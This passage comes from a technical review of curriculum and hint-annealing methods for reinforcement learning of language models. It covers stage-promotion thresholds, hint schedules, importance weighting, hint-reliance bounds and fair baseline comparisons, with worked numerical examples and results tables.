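| 20 | 21% | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The teacher can use fewer rollouts by keeping the short test and confirming each pass with a fresh test of 100 rollouts. A student with an 80% success rate then has about a 1.2% chance of passing within ten attempts, and each attempt takes 41 rollouts on average. The teacher must exclude the first 20 rollouts from the second test's result, because it runs that test only when those rollouts went well.

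A moving average has the same problem, though less obviously. In *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (2022), a student learning to place cubes moves on when its average success rate, updated after every episode, exceeds 90%. If such an average covered the last 20 episodes and required 18 successes, a student that stayed at 80% would have at least a 90% chance of passing within 200 episodes, because those episodes contain ten separate groups of 20.

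Another option is to require several passes in a row. With tests of 20 rollouts, a student with an 80% success rate has only a 0.2% chance of passing five in a row within ten tests, but one with a 95% success rate needs more than six tests on average. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues (2026) required five passes above 90% when they trained a small language model to decide which of two points in a diagram is connected to a given starting point. The connecting path grew longer at each stage.

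Each test used 1,000 diagrams, so a model was unlikely to pass even once by luck. A model with a true accuracy of 88% would exceed 90% less than 3% of the time. Requiring five passes also gave the model more practice and showed that its accuracy was stable while its parameters were still changing. The model learned from correct answers rather than rewards, so Gatmiry and colleagues' results may not fully apply to reinforcement learning.

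A teacher can also make promotion reversible. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), which trains language models to use software tools, raises the difficulty when a batch's average reward is above one threshold and reduces it when the average is below a second, lower threshold. Between the two thresholds, the difficulty stays the same. A student that moves up by luck goes back down if its average reward then drops below the lower threshold.

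Schools have used similar thresholds in mastery learning, which Benjamin Bloom proposed in 1968. Pupils must reach a level such as 90% on a test before they start the next unit. Research has found that mastery learning has an average effect size of 0.59, a moderate to large improvement, and that higher thresholds are associated with better examination results. This is only weak evidence for a high threshold in reinforcement learning, because pupils who fail also receive extra teaching aimed at their mistakes. Pupils who may retake a short test until they pass can also pass by luck.

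### Flat curves and fixed budgets

The teacher can end a stage when the student's score stops rising, instead of when it reaches a chosen threshold. This works even if nobody knows the highest score the student can reach, but a score is also flat before learning begins, as it was for the problems in Zhu and colleagues' study that suddenly became solvable. Noise also makes slow progress hard to see. At a true pass rate of 0.5, the difference between two tests of 100 rollouts has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

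Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, compared several stopping criteria on five simulated control tasks. In the first stage, they rewarded the student only for the task itself. In the second, they gradually added terms for desirable behaviour, such as moving smoothly. They switched stages in one of four ways:

- when the average reward for the task reached 0.5, where 1 was the maximum on most of the tasks;
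- when the student's own estimate of its future reward stayed above a set level;
- when the task reward stopped rising;
- after 250,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 steps.

The plateau test smoothed the rewards and fitted a line that gave less weight to outliers. The line's slope had to stay below 0.001, and the reward had to be more than 1.5 times what a random policy earned. The reward condition prevents a switch before learning has begun, but it would give little protection in the corridor with 20 junctions. A random student almost always earns 0 there, so a single lucky success would satisfy the condition.

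All the criteria led to similar results except the switch after 250,000 steps, which did worse than the others but still better than using the full reward from the start. On the swimming fish task, the first two criteria never triggered a switch, so the student never had to balance speed against smoothness. This gave those two criteria the highest average task rewards in the comparison. Freitag and colleagues chose the plateau criterion because its settings didn't depend on the task or the learning algorithm.

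A fixed budget is easier to apply, but it doesn't adjust to how quickly the student learns. Gatmiry and colleagues tested a fixed budget on a related method that also trains the model on intermediate steps. The model needed 468 passes through the data to reach 95% accuracy with a budget of 25 passes per stage, but only 132 with an accuracy threshold. The fixed budget also produced large swings in accuracy, from 68.1% at the seventh stage to 49.1% at the eleventh, which is no better than guessing. Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the swings to moving on without checking what the model had learned.

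*Curriculum-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quantum Control* (2020) ends a stage after a set number of successes rather than attempts. If that number is 50, a student with an 80% pass rate finishes in about 63 rollouts, while one with a 10% pass rate takes about 500. Weaker students therefore get more practice, but even one that doesn't improve will eventually move on.

### Moving on too soon

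In the last stage of the corridor, the student has to get through three old sections of five junctions each before it reaches the five new ones. If it left each earlier stage with a 95% success rate and has not improved since, it reaches the new junctions in 86% of rollouts. If it left at 80%, it reaches them in only 51%. A student that guesses the new turns needs about 37 rollouts per success in the first case and 63 in the second. If each new stage takes 50 such successes, leaving at 95% instead of 80% saves about 2,300 rollouts over the last three stages. The extra practice is worthwhile if it takes fewer rollouts than that.

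The best threshold may therefore be well below 100%. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared thresholds from 50% to 90% for a student learning to follow written instructions in a simulated world, and found that 70% gave the best performance after 10 billion steps. The researchers suggest that 50% let the student move on before its skills were reliable, while 90% kept it on basic skills for too long.

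A student may also lose a skill after passing its stage. Gatmiry and colleagues repeated their experiment with a memory-saving training method that adjusted only the last five steps of the model's internal reasoning. When the model only moved forward through the stages, its final accuracy was 51.0%, even though a tenth of its examples came from earlier stages. When they tested it on every earlier stage and sent it back to the easiest one it failed, accuracy rose to 97.4%. With ordinary training, going back made almost no difference (99.8%, compared with 99.9% without it). The teacher needs to retest old stages if later training may disrupt what the student learned there.

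### Staying too long

Staying on a stage too long wastes computation. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that moves on when the student meets a performance threshold and drops a task when the student has tried it for too long. Without the first rule, the student spends much of its training on tasks it has already solved.

A threshold that is too high can also stop the curriculum. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), a language model receives an instruction in pieces over several turns, and harder levels have more pieces. When the model had to match the reward it earned with the whole instruction in one turn before advancing, it got stuck at every level, but a lower threshold let it progress.

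Extra practice can also make the policy too narrow. Suppose the next stage reverses one turn in the corridor. A student that takes the old turn 99% of the time still tries the new one about once in 100 rollouts. If further practice raises this to 99.99%, it tries the new turn only once in 10,000. The quantum-control method therefore reduces the randomness of the student's choices during each task and raises it again when the next task begins.

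There is little direct evidence that staying in a stage too long does harm. Short limits on answer length harmed a model in the GLM-4.5 experiments, but this is not a clear case, because the limits made the model unlearn something it could already do. Bengio and colleagues got their lowest errors on the shape task when they switched at the latest point they tried. In the experiments by Freitag and colleagues, switching after 1,000,000 steps worked about as well as switching after 500,000.

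Freitag and colleagues also replaced the student's network with an untrained one at the switch. If the first stage had made the policy too narrow, this should have helped. Instead, training was briefly unstable and ended at similar performance. They tested this on only two tasks, with two runs each, and their learning algorithm rewards the student for keeping its actions varied. A student trained without such a reward could be more likely to keep repeating behavior it learned in the first stage.

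## Taking the hints away

When a student trains on a question and a hint together, the update makes good rollouts more likely given both, but users will supply only the question. The same network handles both inputs, so training with the hint usually changes what the student does without it, but the update doesn't ensure that this change is an improvement.

### When the gain stays with the hint

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) simulated the extreme case. Each hard problem required four decisions, and the same types of decision recurred across problems. The student started with no preference on any of them. A student trained without hints solved none of the hard test problems. Another student always saw the full solution during training, including the final answer. It learned to use the answer it was shown, and its accuracy fell to chance (1%) when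 the solution was removed.

A real language model showed a milder form of the problem. In *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in several languages, with a fixed portion of a worked solution in every prompt. The model earned more reward during training than one trained without hints, but scored lower on the test. Its answers also grew longer, mostly because it repeated itself.

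*Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that updates can increasingly favour solving with hints, because hints can keep providing a learning signal on questions that the student always fails without them. In the paper's training runs, the gradients for hinted and unhinted solving were often nearly perpendicular, so a small step along one would leave performance on the other task almost unchanged. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the two gradients come from different questions, and in a model with billions of parameters, even two batches of unhinted questions may have nearly perpendicular gradients.

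### Shortening the hint

The simplest remedy is to shorten the hint on a fixed schedule. Fan and colleagues reveal a fraction of the worked solution that depends only on the training step t:

fraction revealed = ½ × (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here T is the step at which hints end. A quarter of the way to T, the student still sees 85% of the solution under the cosine schedule, compared with 75% under a linear one. Three-quarters of the way to T, it sees 15% instead of 25%. The cosine schedule gave better average results than linear or exponential decay.

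A schedule can shorten the hint faster than the student learns. In the corridor with 20 junctions, suppose the teacher cuts the hint from 15 turns to 10 while the student is still guessing the last five. The chance of success falls from 1 in 32 to 1 in 1,024, and learning nearly stops. *ADHint* (2025), which sets the hint's length by the difficulty of each question, describes a comparison run with a time-based schedule. Late in that run, the randomness of the model's outputs rose sharply and training collapsed.

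The alternative is to shorten the hint only when the student passes a test. An early example is a method by Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*. It needs a guide, which is an existing policy that can already make some progress on the task:

1. The guide acts for the first h steps of each rollout, and the student acts for the rest.
2. The student trains on these rollouts.
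3. When the guide and student together reach a set score, the teacher reduces h.
4. This continues until h is 0 and the student acts alone.

The effect is similar to a reverse curriculum, but the guide brings the student near the goal, so the teacher doesn't have to place it there. On simulated robot tasks, the method significantly outperformed existing imitation and reinforcement learning methods, particularly when data were scarce. Uchendu and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a guide can make the experience needed grow polynomially with the length of the task instead of exponentially. For example, in the corridor, guessing all 20 turns at once takes about 2^20 rollouts, while learning them one at a time from the end takes about 20 × 2 = 40, if one success is enough to learn each turn.

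But smaller reductions in h need more tests. If every reduction requires a 20-rollout test, removing one turn at a time takes 40 + 400 = 440 rollouts, while removing five at a time takes 128 + 80 = 208. Each reduction also changes the states from which the student starts, and *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that this can make the student unlearn its current policy. A variant in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* avoids the sudden change by drawing h at random for each rollout, so the student practises with both long and short guidance throughout.

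Fan and colleagues divide languages into three groups by how much text is available in them, and stop giving hints to a group once enough of its questions produce a correct rollout with a positive advantage. Those rollouts still include the hint, so passing this test shows that the student is getting a learning signal but doesn't show that it can answer the questions without hints. The method still did well in tests without hints. On one set of multilingual problems, the 7-billion-parameter model gave a correct answer in the right language 28.6% of the time, compared with 26.3% for GRPO with a reward for using the right language.

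Phan and colleagues adjust the hint separately for each question. The student first goes through all the questions without hints. After each pass through the data, a question on which every rollout failed gets one more segment of the reference solution, and a question with at least one success loses a segment. In their analysis, K unhinted rollouts decide which happens, and the hint tends to shrink once the unaided pass rate exceeds

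1 − 2^(−1/K)

With four unhinted rollouts, this threshold is 15.9%. It is low enough to withdraw help early, and a mistaken withdrawal is easy to reverse.

### Mixing in unhinted practice

A teacher can also keep the hints and mix in practice without them, as POPE does with equal numbers of guided and unguided problems. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds hinted versions of any question that the student solves less than half the time. One version includes a correct solution and an incorrect one without labelling them, and another lists the student's own wrong answers. The same update also includes the student's unhinted rollouts. Hard questions go into a store for further practice and leave it when the student solves them at least half the time without help, or when the store is full.

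This exit test measures the right thing. Without hints, a student with 0.8 billion parameters averaged 50.3% on 16 image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for GRPO with the same store of hard questions. A student with 2 billion parameters averaged 62.0%, compared with 59.2% for GRPO.

Hinted and unhinted rollouts should not share a GRPO group, though, because *ADHint* points out that the hinted ones then dominate the advantages. Suppose four hinted rollouts all succeed and one of four unhinted rollouts does. In a single group of eight, the mean reward is 0.625 and each success gets an advantage of 0.77, so four-fifths of the positive advantage goes to hinted rollouts. In separate groups, the hinted rollouts would all get 0, and the one unhinted success would get 1.73.

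Even with separate groups, the teacher has to decide how much the hinted ones should count. The method in *Teach to Learn*, called HATCH, reduces their weight during training, which its authors call hint annealing. The student writes four hints for each question it fails completely, using the reference solution, and then attempts the question eight times with each hint. HATCH multiplies the advantages of these hinted rollouts by

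β = κ × [all-wrong groups / (all-wrong groups + mixed groups)]^γ

It limits β to between 0 and 1, counts only the groups from unhinted attempts, and smooths the counts over time. With κ = 1 and γ = 5, β is 0.59 when 90% of these groups are all wrong and 0.03 when half are. Hints therefore have a large effect only while the student can learn little from its unhinted attempts.

On Qwen3-8B, the choice of weighting made a large difference to average accuracy without hints on nine mathematics benchmarks:

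| Weight of hinted rollouts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No hints (ordinary GRPO) | 47.58% |
| Constant | 44.96% |
| Straight-line decay | 48.25% |
| Exponential decay in stages | 51.25% |
| HATCH's rule | 53.76% |

Hints did more harm than good when their weight was constant. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of HATCH's rule somewhat, because HATCH tried three values of γ on the same nine benchmarks and kept the best. But the two fixed schedules also beat the constant weight by more than 3 points, and the standard deviation between runs in the main experiments was at most 0.8 points.

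The same model writes the hints and solves the questions, so learning one task can interfere with the other. HATCH removes any part of the hint-writing update that points directly against the solving update. Without this step, accuracy was 51.93%.

### Deleting the hint from the input

In the methods so far, training on a hinted rollout teaches the student what to do when it sees the hint. The trainer can instead let the student write a solution with the hint, then delete the hint and train the student as if it had written the solution from the question alone. This trains the student to solve problems without hints, as users will need it to, but it changes the mathematics of the update.

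Let P(τ) be the probability of a rollout τ given the question alone, and P_h(τ) its probability given the question and the hint. Let r(τ) be 1 if the rollout is correct and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the unaided pass rate p is

∇p = average over τ from P of [r(τ) × ∇log P(τ)]

This formula assumes that the rollouts come from P. If they come from P_h, each one needs a correction, called an importance weight:

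∇p = average over τ from P_h of [P(τ)/P_h(τ) × r(τ) × ∇log P(τ)]

The weights cancel most of the benefit of the hint. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the student succeeds half the time with the hint, the average weight of a correct hinted rollout is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The corrected update is therefore no larger on average than it would be without hints. Leaving out the weights makes the update much larger, but the update is no longer the gradient of p. It trains the student to imitate its hinted successes, including any whose reasoning makes no sense without the hint.

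Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beacon*, take a middle course in training a model that can run code to examine images. When all eight rollouts on a problem fail, a stronger model supplies a hint without the answer, and the student tries eight more times. The update then deletes the hint and weights each token by the ratio

current probability given the question alone / old probability given the question and hint

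GRPO limits the effect of ratios outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. If the hint raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.9, the ratio is about 0.011. In a correct rollout, the update for that token is only 1.1% as strong as it would be without the weight. In an incorrect rollout, the limit removes the update for that token. The student therefore learns mainly from steps it might have taken without the hint.

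Adding hints to the full training method raised Beacon's average accuracy on 13 benchmarks from 57.75% to 58.98%. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of deleting the hints from the effect of having them.

Phan and colleagues filter the rollouts instead of using the weights. Their student imitates a hinted solution only if it earned more reward than every unhinted attempt at the same question. In the simulation, the reference solutions were wrong about three of the eight types of hard decision. Training directly on them gave 12.8% accuracy on hard problems, and the method without its filter did about the same. With the filter, accuracy was 99.5%, although an average of only 7.4 solutions per run passed it. So few were enough because the same decisions recurred across problems, which may not happen with real questions. On four mathematics benchmarks, a real 3-billion-parameter model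 trained with the method averaged 26.8%, compared with 19.7% for GRPO.

How much of a solution to reveal is also a different question when the hint becomes part of the training target. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, let the student continue from the opening of a reference solution. They train it to produce the whole text, opening included, from the question alone. If the continuation fails, they use the reference itself. Ideally, the training solutions would look like the student's own correct solutions. They measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For one continuation, they prove that

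distance = log(p/π(reference)) − d × S + (1 − d) × log(1 − d)

Here π(reference) is the probability that the student would write the reference unaided, d is the probability that the student finishes correctly in its own way, and S is the negative log probability of the part of the reference the student has to replace. The first term doesn't depend on the length of the opening, and the last term is never below −0.37, so the best opening roughly maximizes d × S. This can favor a short opening with d = 0.3 and S = 100, where the product is 30, over a long one with d = 0.9 and S = 10, where it is 9, even though the student succeeds only a third as often with the short one.

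Their method, Adaptive Reference Guidance (ARG), learns which hint lengths work best across questions. On five sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B trained with ARG solved 67.33% of the problems at least once in 12 attempts, compared with 64.00% with GRPO and 66.67% with the next-best method. The sets contain 150 problems in total, so ARG's lead over the next-best method is one problem.

In a control experiment, the student made eight more attempts without any opening. This rescued 32.5% of the all-wrong groups, compared with 66.0% with ARG. So about half of the groups that a hint seems to rescue may need only more attempts.

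Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, keep hints out of the student's input from the start. A larger model writes solutions, and when it gets stuck, a tutor model cuts the text back to the last useful step and inserts a hint in the larger model's style. The hints reveal more when the larger model stalls and less when it makes progress. The student then learns from the finished text by ordinary supervised training. Its accuracy on three years of AIME problems was 64.4%, compared with 60.6% after training on unedited solutions. The student also learned to write itself cues that resembled the inserted hints.

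### Hint reliance

The ratio P(τ)/P_h(τ) can also be used to choose hints. Xia and colleagues' method, HiLL, trains a second model, the hinter, to write them. When all eight of the student's rollouts on a question fail, the hinter receives the question, one failed rollout and the reference solution, and writes four hints. The student makes eight attempts with each hint, and the attempts made with the highest-scoring hint replace the failed rollouts. The hint stays in the input when the student is updated, so any benefit has to carry over to attempts without the hint.

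Xia and colleagues define the hint reliance of a rollout as

ρ(τ) = log P_h(τ) − log P(τ)

A ρ(τ) near 0 means the student would have been about as likely to write the rollout without the hint. A large value means the rollout depended on the hint. The hint reliance, ρ, is the average of ρ(τ) over the correct hinted rollouts.

Let p_h be the pass rate with the hint and p the pass rate without it. The probability of a correct rollout is the probability of being correct at all, multiplied by the probability of that rollout among the correct ones:

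P_h(τ) = p_h × P_h(τ | correct)

P(τ) = p × P(τ | correct)

Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

ρ(τ) = log(p_h/p) + log[P_h(τ | correct)/P(τ | correct)]

Averaged over the correct hinted rollouts, the last term is the KL divergence D between the student's correct solutions with and without the hint:

ρ = log(p_h/p) + D

Since D is never negative, ρ is at least log(p_h/p), and rearranging gives the bound

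p ≥ p_h × exp(−ρ)

If p_h is 0.5, a reliance of 2 guarantees an unaided pass rate of at least 0.5 × e^(−2), or about 6.8%. A reliance of 6 guarantees only about 0.12%.

The student's true unaided pass rate can be much higher than the bound. Suppose that without a hint, the student solves a problem by algebra 10% of the time and by geometry 0.1% of the time. With a hint, it solves the problem half the time, always by geometry. Then ρ is log(0.5/0.001), or about 6.2, and the bound guarantees an unaided pass rate of at least 0.1%, although the actual rate is 10.1%.

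### What the bound leaves open

Xia and colleagues take the bound to mean that low reliance gives stronger transfer from hinted to unhinted success. But p in the bound is the pass rate of the current policy, before it trains on the hinted rollouts. The bound doesn't show how much that training will raise p, which is the quantity the teacher needs.

The bound also limits how low ρ can be. If the student solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts without the hint and p_h is 0.5, ρ must be at least log(0.5/0.0001), or about 8.5, however well the hint is written. A hint for such a problem can have low reliance only if it hardly helps. For ρ to be 2 at the same p_h, the student must already solve the problem at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. At 6.8%, the student still fails eight times in a row 57% of the time, so HiLL will encounter many such problems.

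Reliance is more useful for comparing hints for the same question. If two hints give the same pass rate, log(p_h/p) is also the same, and the hint with lower reliance leads to solutions more like those the student would write unaided. Such solutions plausibly carry over better when the hint is removed, but this is a hypothesis about training that the proof doesn't cover.

In practice, HiLL divides each rollout's reliance by its length in tokens before averaging. The bound doesn't apply to the resulting average, ρ̂. For example, in a rollout of 1,000 tokens, a reliance of 8.5 becomes 0.0085. Using that value in the bound would imply a pass rate of at least 49.6% on a problem the student solves once in 10,000 attempts.

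The hinter's reward for a valid hint is

R = [1 − p_h^8 − (1 − p_h)^8] × exp(−max(ρ̂, 0)/0.3)

The first factor is the chance of a useful group of eight, with p_h estimated from the student's attempts. The second, called the transfer weight, falls as reliance rises. An invalid hint, such as one that leaks the answer, gets a reward of −0.2. In one published example, the pass rate was about 1/8 with a short hint to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it, and about 3/8 with a 108-word hint that set up the equations. The first factor is 0.66 for the short hint and 0.98 for the long one, so the short hint gets a higher reward only if its ρ̂ is at least 0.12 lower.

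Dividing by length also makes a leaked answer hard to detect. If a hint raises the probability of the correct final number from 0.001 to nearly 1, it adds 6.9 to ρ, but only 0.007 to ρ̂ in a 1,000-token rollout, which lowers the reward by about 2%. In another published example, the problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid. The correct answer is 25, and the hint from the version with transfer weighting describes "a result just above 25".

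### Results and costs

Xia and colleagues tested two students, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, without hints. They compared HiLL with GRPO and methods that use outside help in other ways. LUFFY adds a solution from a stronger model to each group, Scaf-GRPO gives hints from a stronger model, and SAGE has the student write its own hints from the reference solution. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and on two benchmarks in other subjects.

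| Method | Llama, mathematics | Llama, other | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.8 | 22.5 | 37.8 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 21.9 | 33.1 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| LUFFY | 14.7 | 21.4 | 41.7 | 48.6 |
| Scaf-GRPO | 21.5 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| SAGE | 23.9 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 48.6 |
| HiLL without transfer weight | 23.7 | 34.5 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 35.3 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

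In mathematics, HiLL beat GRPO by 2.7 points with Llama and 3.1 with Qwen. The transfer weight accounts for 0.9 and 1.5 of those points. It kept the student's reliance on hints low during training, whereas reliance rose steadily without it, and it made the hints shorter, with fewer formulas. So penalizing reliance seems to help, though the bound doesn't explain why. The differences are small enough for chance to matter, especially as Xia and colleagues tested the student every 50 steps and reported its best result.

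HiLL is also slower than GRPO. Its average training step took about 3.8 times as long for Llama and 2.6 times as long for Qwen, so its 500 steps took as long as about 1,900 or 1,300 steps of GRPO. The table doesn't show what GRPO would have achieved in that time. HiLL also beat GRPO in the HATCH paper's tests on three other models, but by smaller margins of 0.35, 0.72 and 1.86 points.

### How to spot dependence on hints

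The following procedure combines the checks that these studies suggest:

1. Before training, set aside questions that have hints but that the student will never train on. Measure its pass rate on them with and without the hints. With 400 questions and a pass rate near 50%, one attempt at each gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so small changes need more attempts.
2. Repeat both measurements during training, and judge progress by the score without hints. These invented results show how to read the two scores together:

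| Student | With hints | Without hints | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | Starting point |
| A, after training | 85% | 6% | It has learned to use the hints |
| B, after training | 85% | 45% | Much of the gain carries over |
| C, after training | 50% | 48% | It hardly needs the hints |

3. Don't treat a gap between the scores as proof of dependence, because a good hint should help any student. KnowRL's student still did better with hints after training, even though its score without them had also risen.
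4. Train a second student without hints, and let it use the same amount of computation for extra attempts. Otherwise, hints may get the credit for successes that came from trying again.
5. Give the student hints that belong to other questions, and hints with a deliberate error. If it repeats the error on questions that it can solve unaided, it is copying without checking.
6. Read some of the rollouts. Phan and colleagues' model, when it always had the full solution, earned high rewards with extremely short answers. Xia and colleagues found that introducing the hint with words such as "Here is a hint" led the student to write "Given the hint", which makes less sense when there is none.
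7. Calculate ρ for the correct hinted rollouts without dividing by length, and see which tokens contribute most. If most of it comes from the final answer, the student is probably copying. If it comes from one step in the middle, that step is probably what the student still has to learn.

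## Testing whether a curriculum helps on harder tasks

A student that solves the target task without hints might have learned it just as well by practising it directly for the same length of time. To test whether the curriculum helped, researchers have to train other students directly on the target task with the same total computation as the curriculum student, including what it used in its early stages.

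### A fair comparison

The most useful baselines for a curriculum are a student trained only on the target task, one trained on a uniform mixture of all the tasks, and one trained on the same tasks in another order. If the curriculum student beats only the first, the easier tasks helped, but their order may not have mattered. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) isolates the effect of order in supervised training on mathematics by keeping the data, objective and budget the same and presenting the examples in random order, from easy to hard, or from hard to easy.

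Two training runs with the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. Harder problems usually need longer answers, so a schedule with many easy problems uses less computation per step.

Narvekar and colleagues distinguish weak transfer, which excludes the time spent on earlier tasks, from strong transfer, which includes it. The strictest version also includes the effort of designing the curriculum, though most studies leave that out. Excluding the earlier tasks is reasonable if they take few resources, as when a robot practises in a simulator before using real hardware.

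They list four measures of performance on the target task:

- The jumpstart is the student's initial advantage when it begins the target task.
- Time to threshold is how long it takes to reach a chosen score.
- Asymptotic performance is the final score once learning has levelled off.
- Total reward is what the student earns up to a fixed stopping point.

Suppose that two students get 10,000 rollouts each. One practises the target task throughout, and the other spends its first 4,000 rollouts on easier tasks. Regular tests on the target task give these invented success rates:

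| Total rollouts | Target only | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 30% | 25% |
| 6,000 | 55% | 60% |
| 8,000 | 75% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 75% |

The result depends on the measure and on whether the first 4,000 rollouts count. If they don't, the curriculum student's first 6,000 rollouts on the target task compete with the other student's first 6,000. The table assumes that scores change steadily between tests and gives the curriculum student's result first:

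| Measure | Early stages free | Early stages counted |
|---|---|---|
| Score when the curriculum student starts the target | 25% against 0% | 25% against 30% |
| Rollouts to reach 60% | 2,000 against 6,500 | 6,000 against 6,500 |
| Rollouts to reach 70% | 4,000 against 7,500 | 8,000 against 7,500 |
| Last score | 75% against 55% | 75% against 85% |
| Successes on the target | 3,600 against 1,350 | 3,600 against 4,250 |

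The curriculum does better on every measure when training in its early stages is not counted, but only on the time to reach 60% when that training is counted. If both students could train until neither improved further, counting the early stages would no longer affect the final score.

### When the stages cost less than the target

Let N(B | A) be the number of samples a student needs to get from policy A to policy B. A curriculum takes it from its starting policy π₀ through π₁, π₂ and so on to the target policy π_L. This saves samples if

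N(π₁ | π₀) + N(π₂ | π₁) + … + N(π_L | π_(L−1)) < N(π_L | π₀)

In *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the condition that a curriculum helps when its stages together take fewer attempts than direct training. This is true by definition, and the harder question is when each stage takes few attempts. They measure a stage's difficulty by how much rarer a correct solution is under the student's current policy than under the policy it is trying to learn. If a correct solution is 32 times rarer, the student needs roughly 32 attempts to produce one. When direct training takes C^L attempts and each of the L stages takes about C, the curriculum reduces the number of attempts by a factor of C^L / (L × C).

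In the corridor with 20 junctions, C is 32 for stages of five junctions, and L is 4. The factor is 32⁴/(4 × 32) = 8,192. Other ways of dividing the corridor give different totals, if one success is enough to learn a stage:

| New junctions in each stage | Expected rollouts |
|---|---|
| 1, twenty times | 40 |
| 2, ten times | 40 |
| 5, four times | 128 |
| 10, twice | 2,048 |
| 15, then 5 | 32,800 |
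| 20, once | 1,048,576 |

When the stages are uneven, the hardest one accounts for most of the total. So a curriculum with one large jump in difficulty is little better than its worst stage, no matter how many easy stages it also has.

The condition fails if the stages don't build on each other. If the correct turns changed at every stage, a student guessing at every junction would need 1,082,400 rollouts to get through corridors of 5, 10, 15 and 20 junctions, slightly more than for the long corridor alone. The curriculum also saves few rollouts when the student starts with a 90% chance of turning correctly at each junction. The student needs about 8.2 rollouts for one success on the whole corridor, compared with 6.8 for the four stages together.

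### A proof for chains of reasoning

To show that large savings are possible when a language model learns by reinforcement, Bu and colleagues describe a task as a hidden chain of choices. In one version, the input is a row of d bits, and the student must say whether the number of 1s in k secret positions is odd. It chooses a position, reads the bit, updates a running result and repeats. Before training, it chooses at random among roughly d options at each step, so its chance of making every choice correctly, including when to stop, is about 1/d^(k+1).

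A wrong chain still gives the right answer half the time, because the answer is a single bit. The student can recognise a good choice only by averaging over many attempts. If the good choice differs from the others by Δ in its effect on the reward signal, detecting the difference takes about 1/Δ² samples.

In direct training, the right first choice helps only if all the later choices are also right, so the difference is about 1/d^(k+1) and the student needs about d^(2k+2) samples. In the curriculum, each stage adds one choice to those the student has already learned, so the difference is about 1/d. Each stage takes about d² samples, and the whole curriculum takes about (k + 1) × d². The proof covers a curriculum that lengthens the chain at each stage and one that reveals the start of the chain and then shortens this hint.

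Ignoring constants and logarithms, these formulas give 16.8 million and 256 samples for d = 8 and k = 3. In a simulation with these values, both curricula converged after 76 samples and direct training after 1,600,076.

The comparison favours the curriculum in some ways. The lower bound for direct training allows only one large update, while the curriculum student gets k + 1 updates. The curriculum also needs a teacher that can check intermediate results or reveal correct choices, whereas the direct student gets feedback only on whether its final answer is right. The curriculum student can already combine two bits, so it only has to learn which positions to read.

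Bu and colleagues found much smaller gains on real tasks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, Blocksworld (a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks) and MATH (competition problems in five levels). Average pass@1 was 4.7% without a curriculum, 6.4% with increasing depth and 5.7% with decreasing hints. Average pass@256 was 50.1%, 52.3% and 52.1%, respectively. On MATH, the hint curriculum lowered pass@1 from 7.0% to 4.3%.

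### An argument that assumes the benefit

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, give a more general argument about sample counts. They assume that earlier stages are easier and can tolerate larger errors, so each stage needs only 1/q² as many samples as the next one, for some q above 1. If the last of K stages needs M samples, the curriculum needs

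M × (1 + 1/q² + 1/q⁴ + … + 1/q^(2(K−1)))

They write the number of samples direct training needs as m × M, with m above 1. The curriculum therefore saves samples if the sum in brackets is less than m. In their example, K is 3, q is 1.4 and m is 1.8. The sum is 1.77, so the curriculum saves less than 2% of the samples. If m were 1.75, the curriculum would need more samples than direct training.

The value of m reflects how much the earlier stages reduce the training that the last one needs. Parashar and colleagues assume this value, but an experiment would have to establish it. Their sample counts are also upper bounds, which may be far above the number of samples training needs.

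The guarantee also allows a further error that grows with the difference between the optimal values of the earlier tasks and those of the target, and more samples don't remove it. This fits the corridor whose correct turns change from stage to stage, where mastering a short version doesn't help the student solve the target.

### Easier tasks and their order

Parashar and colleagues' experiments include most of the comparisons a fair test needs. They divided Blocksworld, Countdown and MATH into trivial, easy, medium and hard levels, and kept a still harder level for testing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO under several schedules. In the strict-order schedule, the model finishes each level before starting the next. The bell-curve schedules also move from easy to hard but mix in neighbouring levels. The curve's centre reaches the middle of the difficulty scale after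 6%, 25% or 40% of training, and the faster schedules use a wider curve. The cosine schedule starts with mostly trivial problems and gradually reverses the proportions until most are hard.

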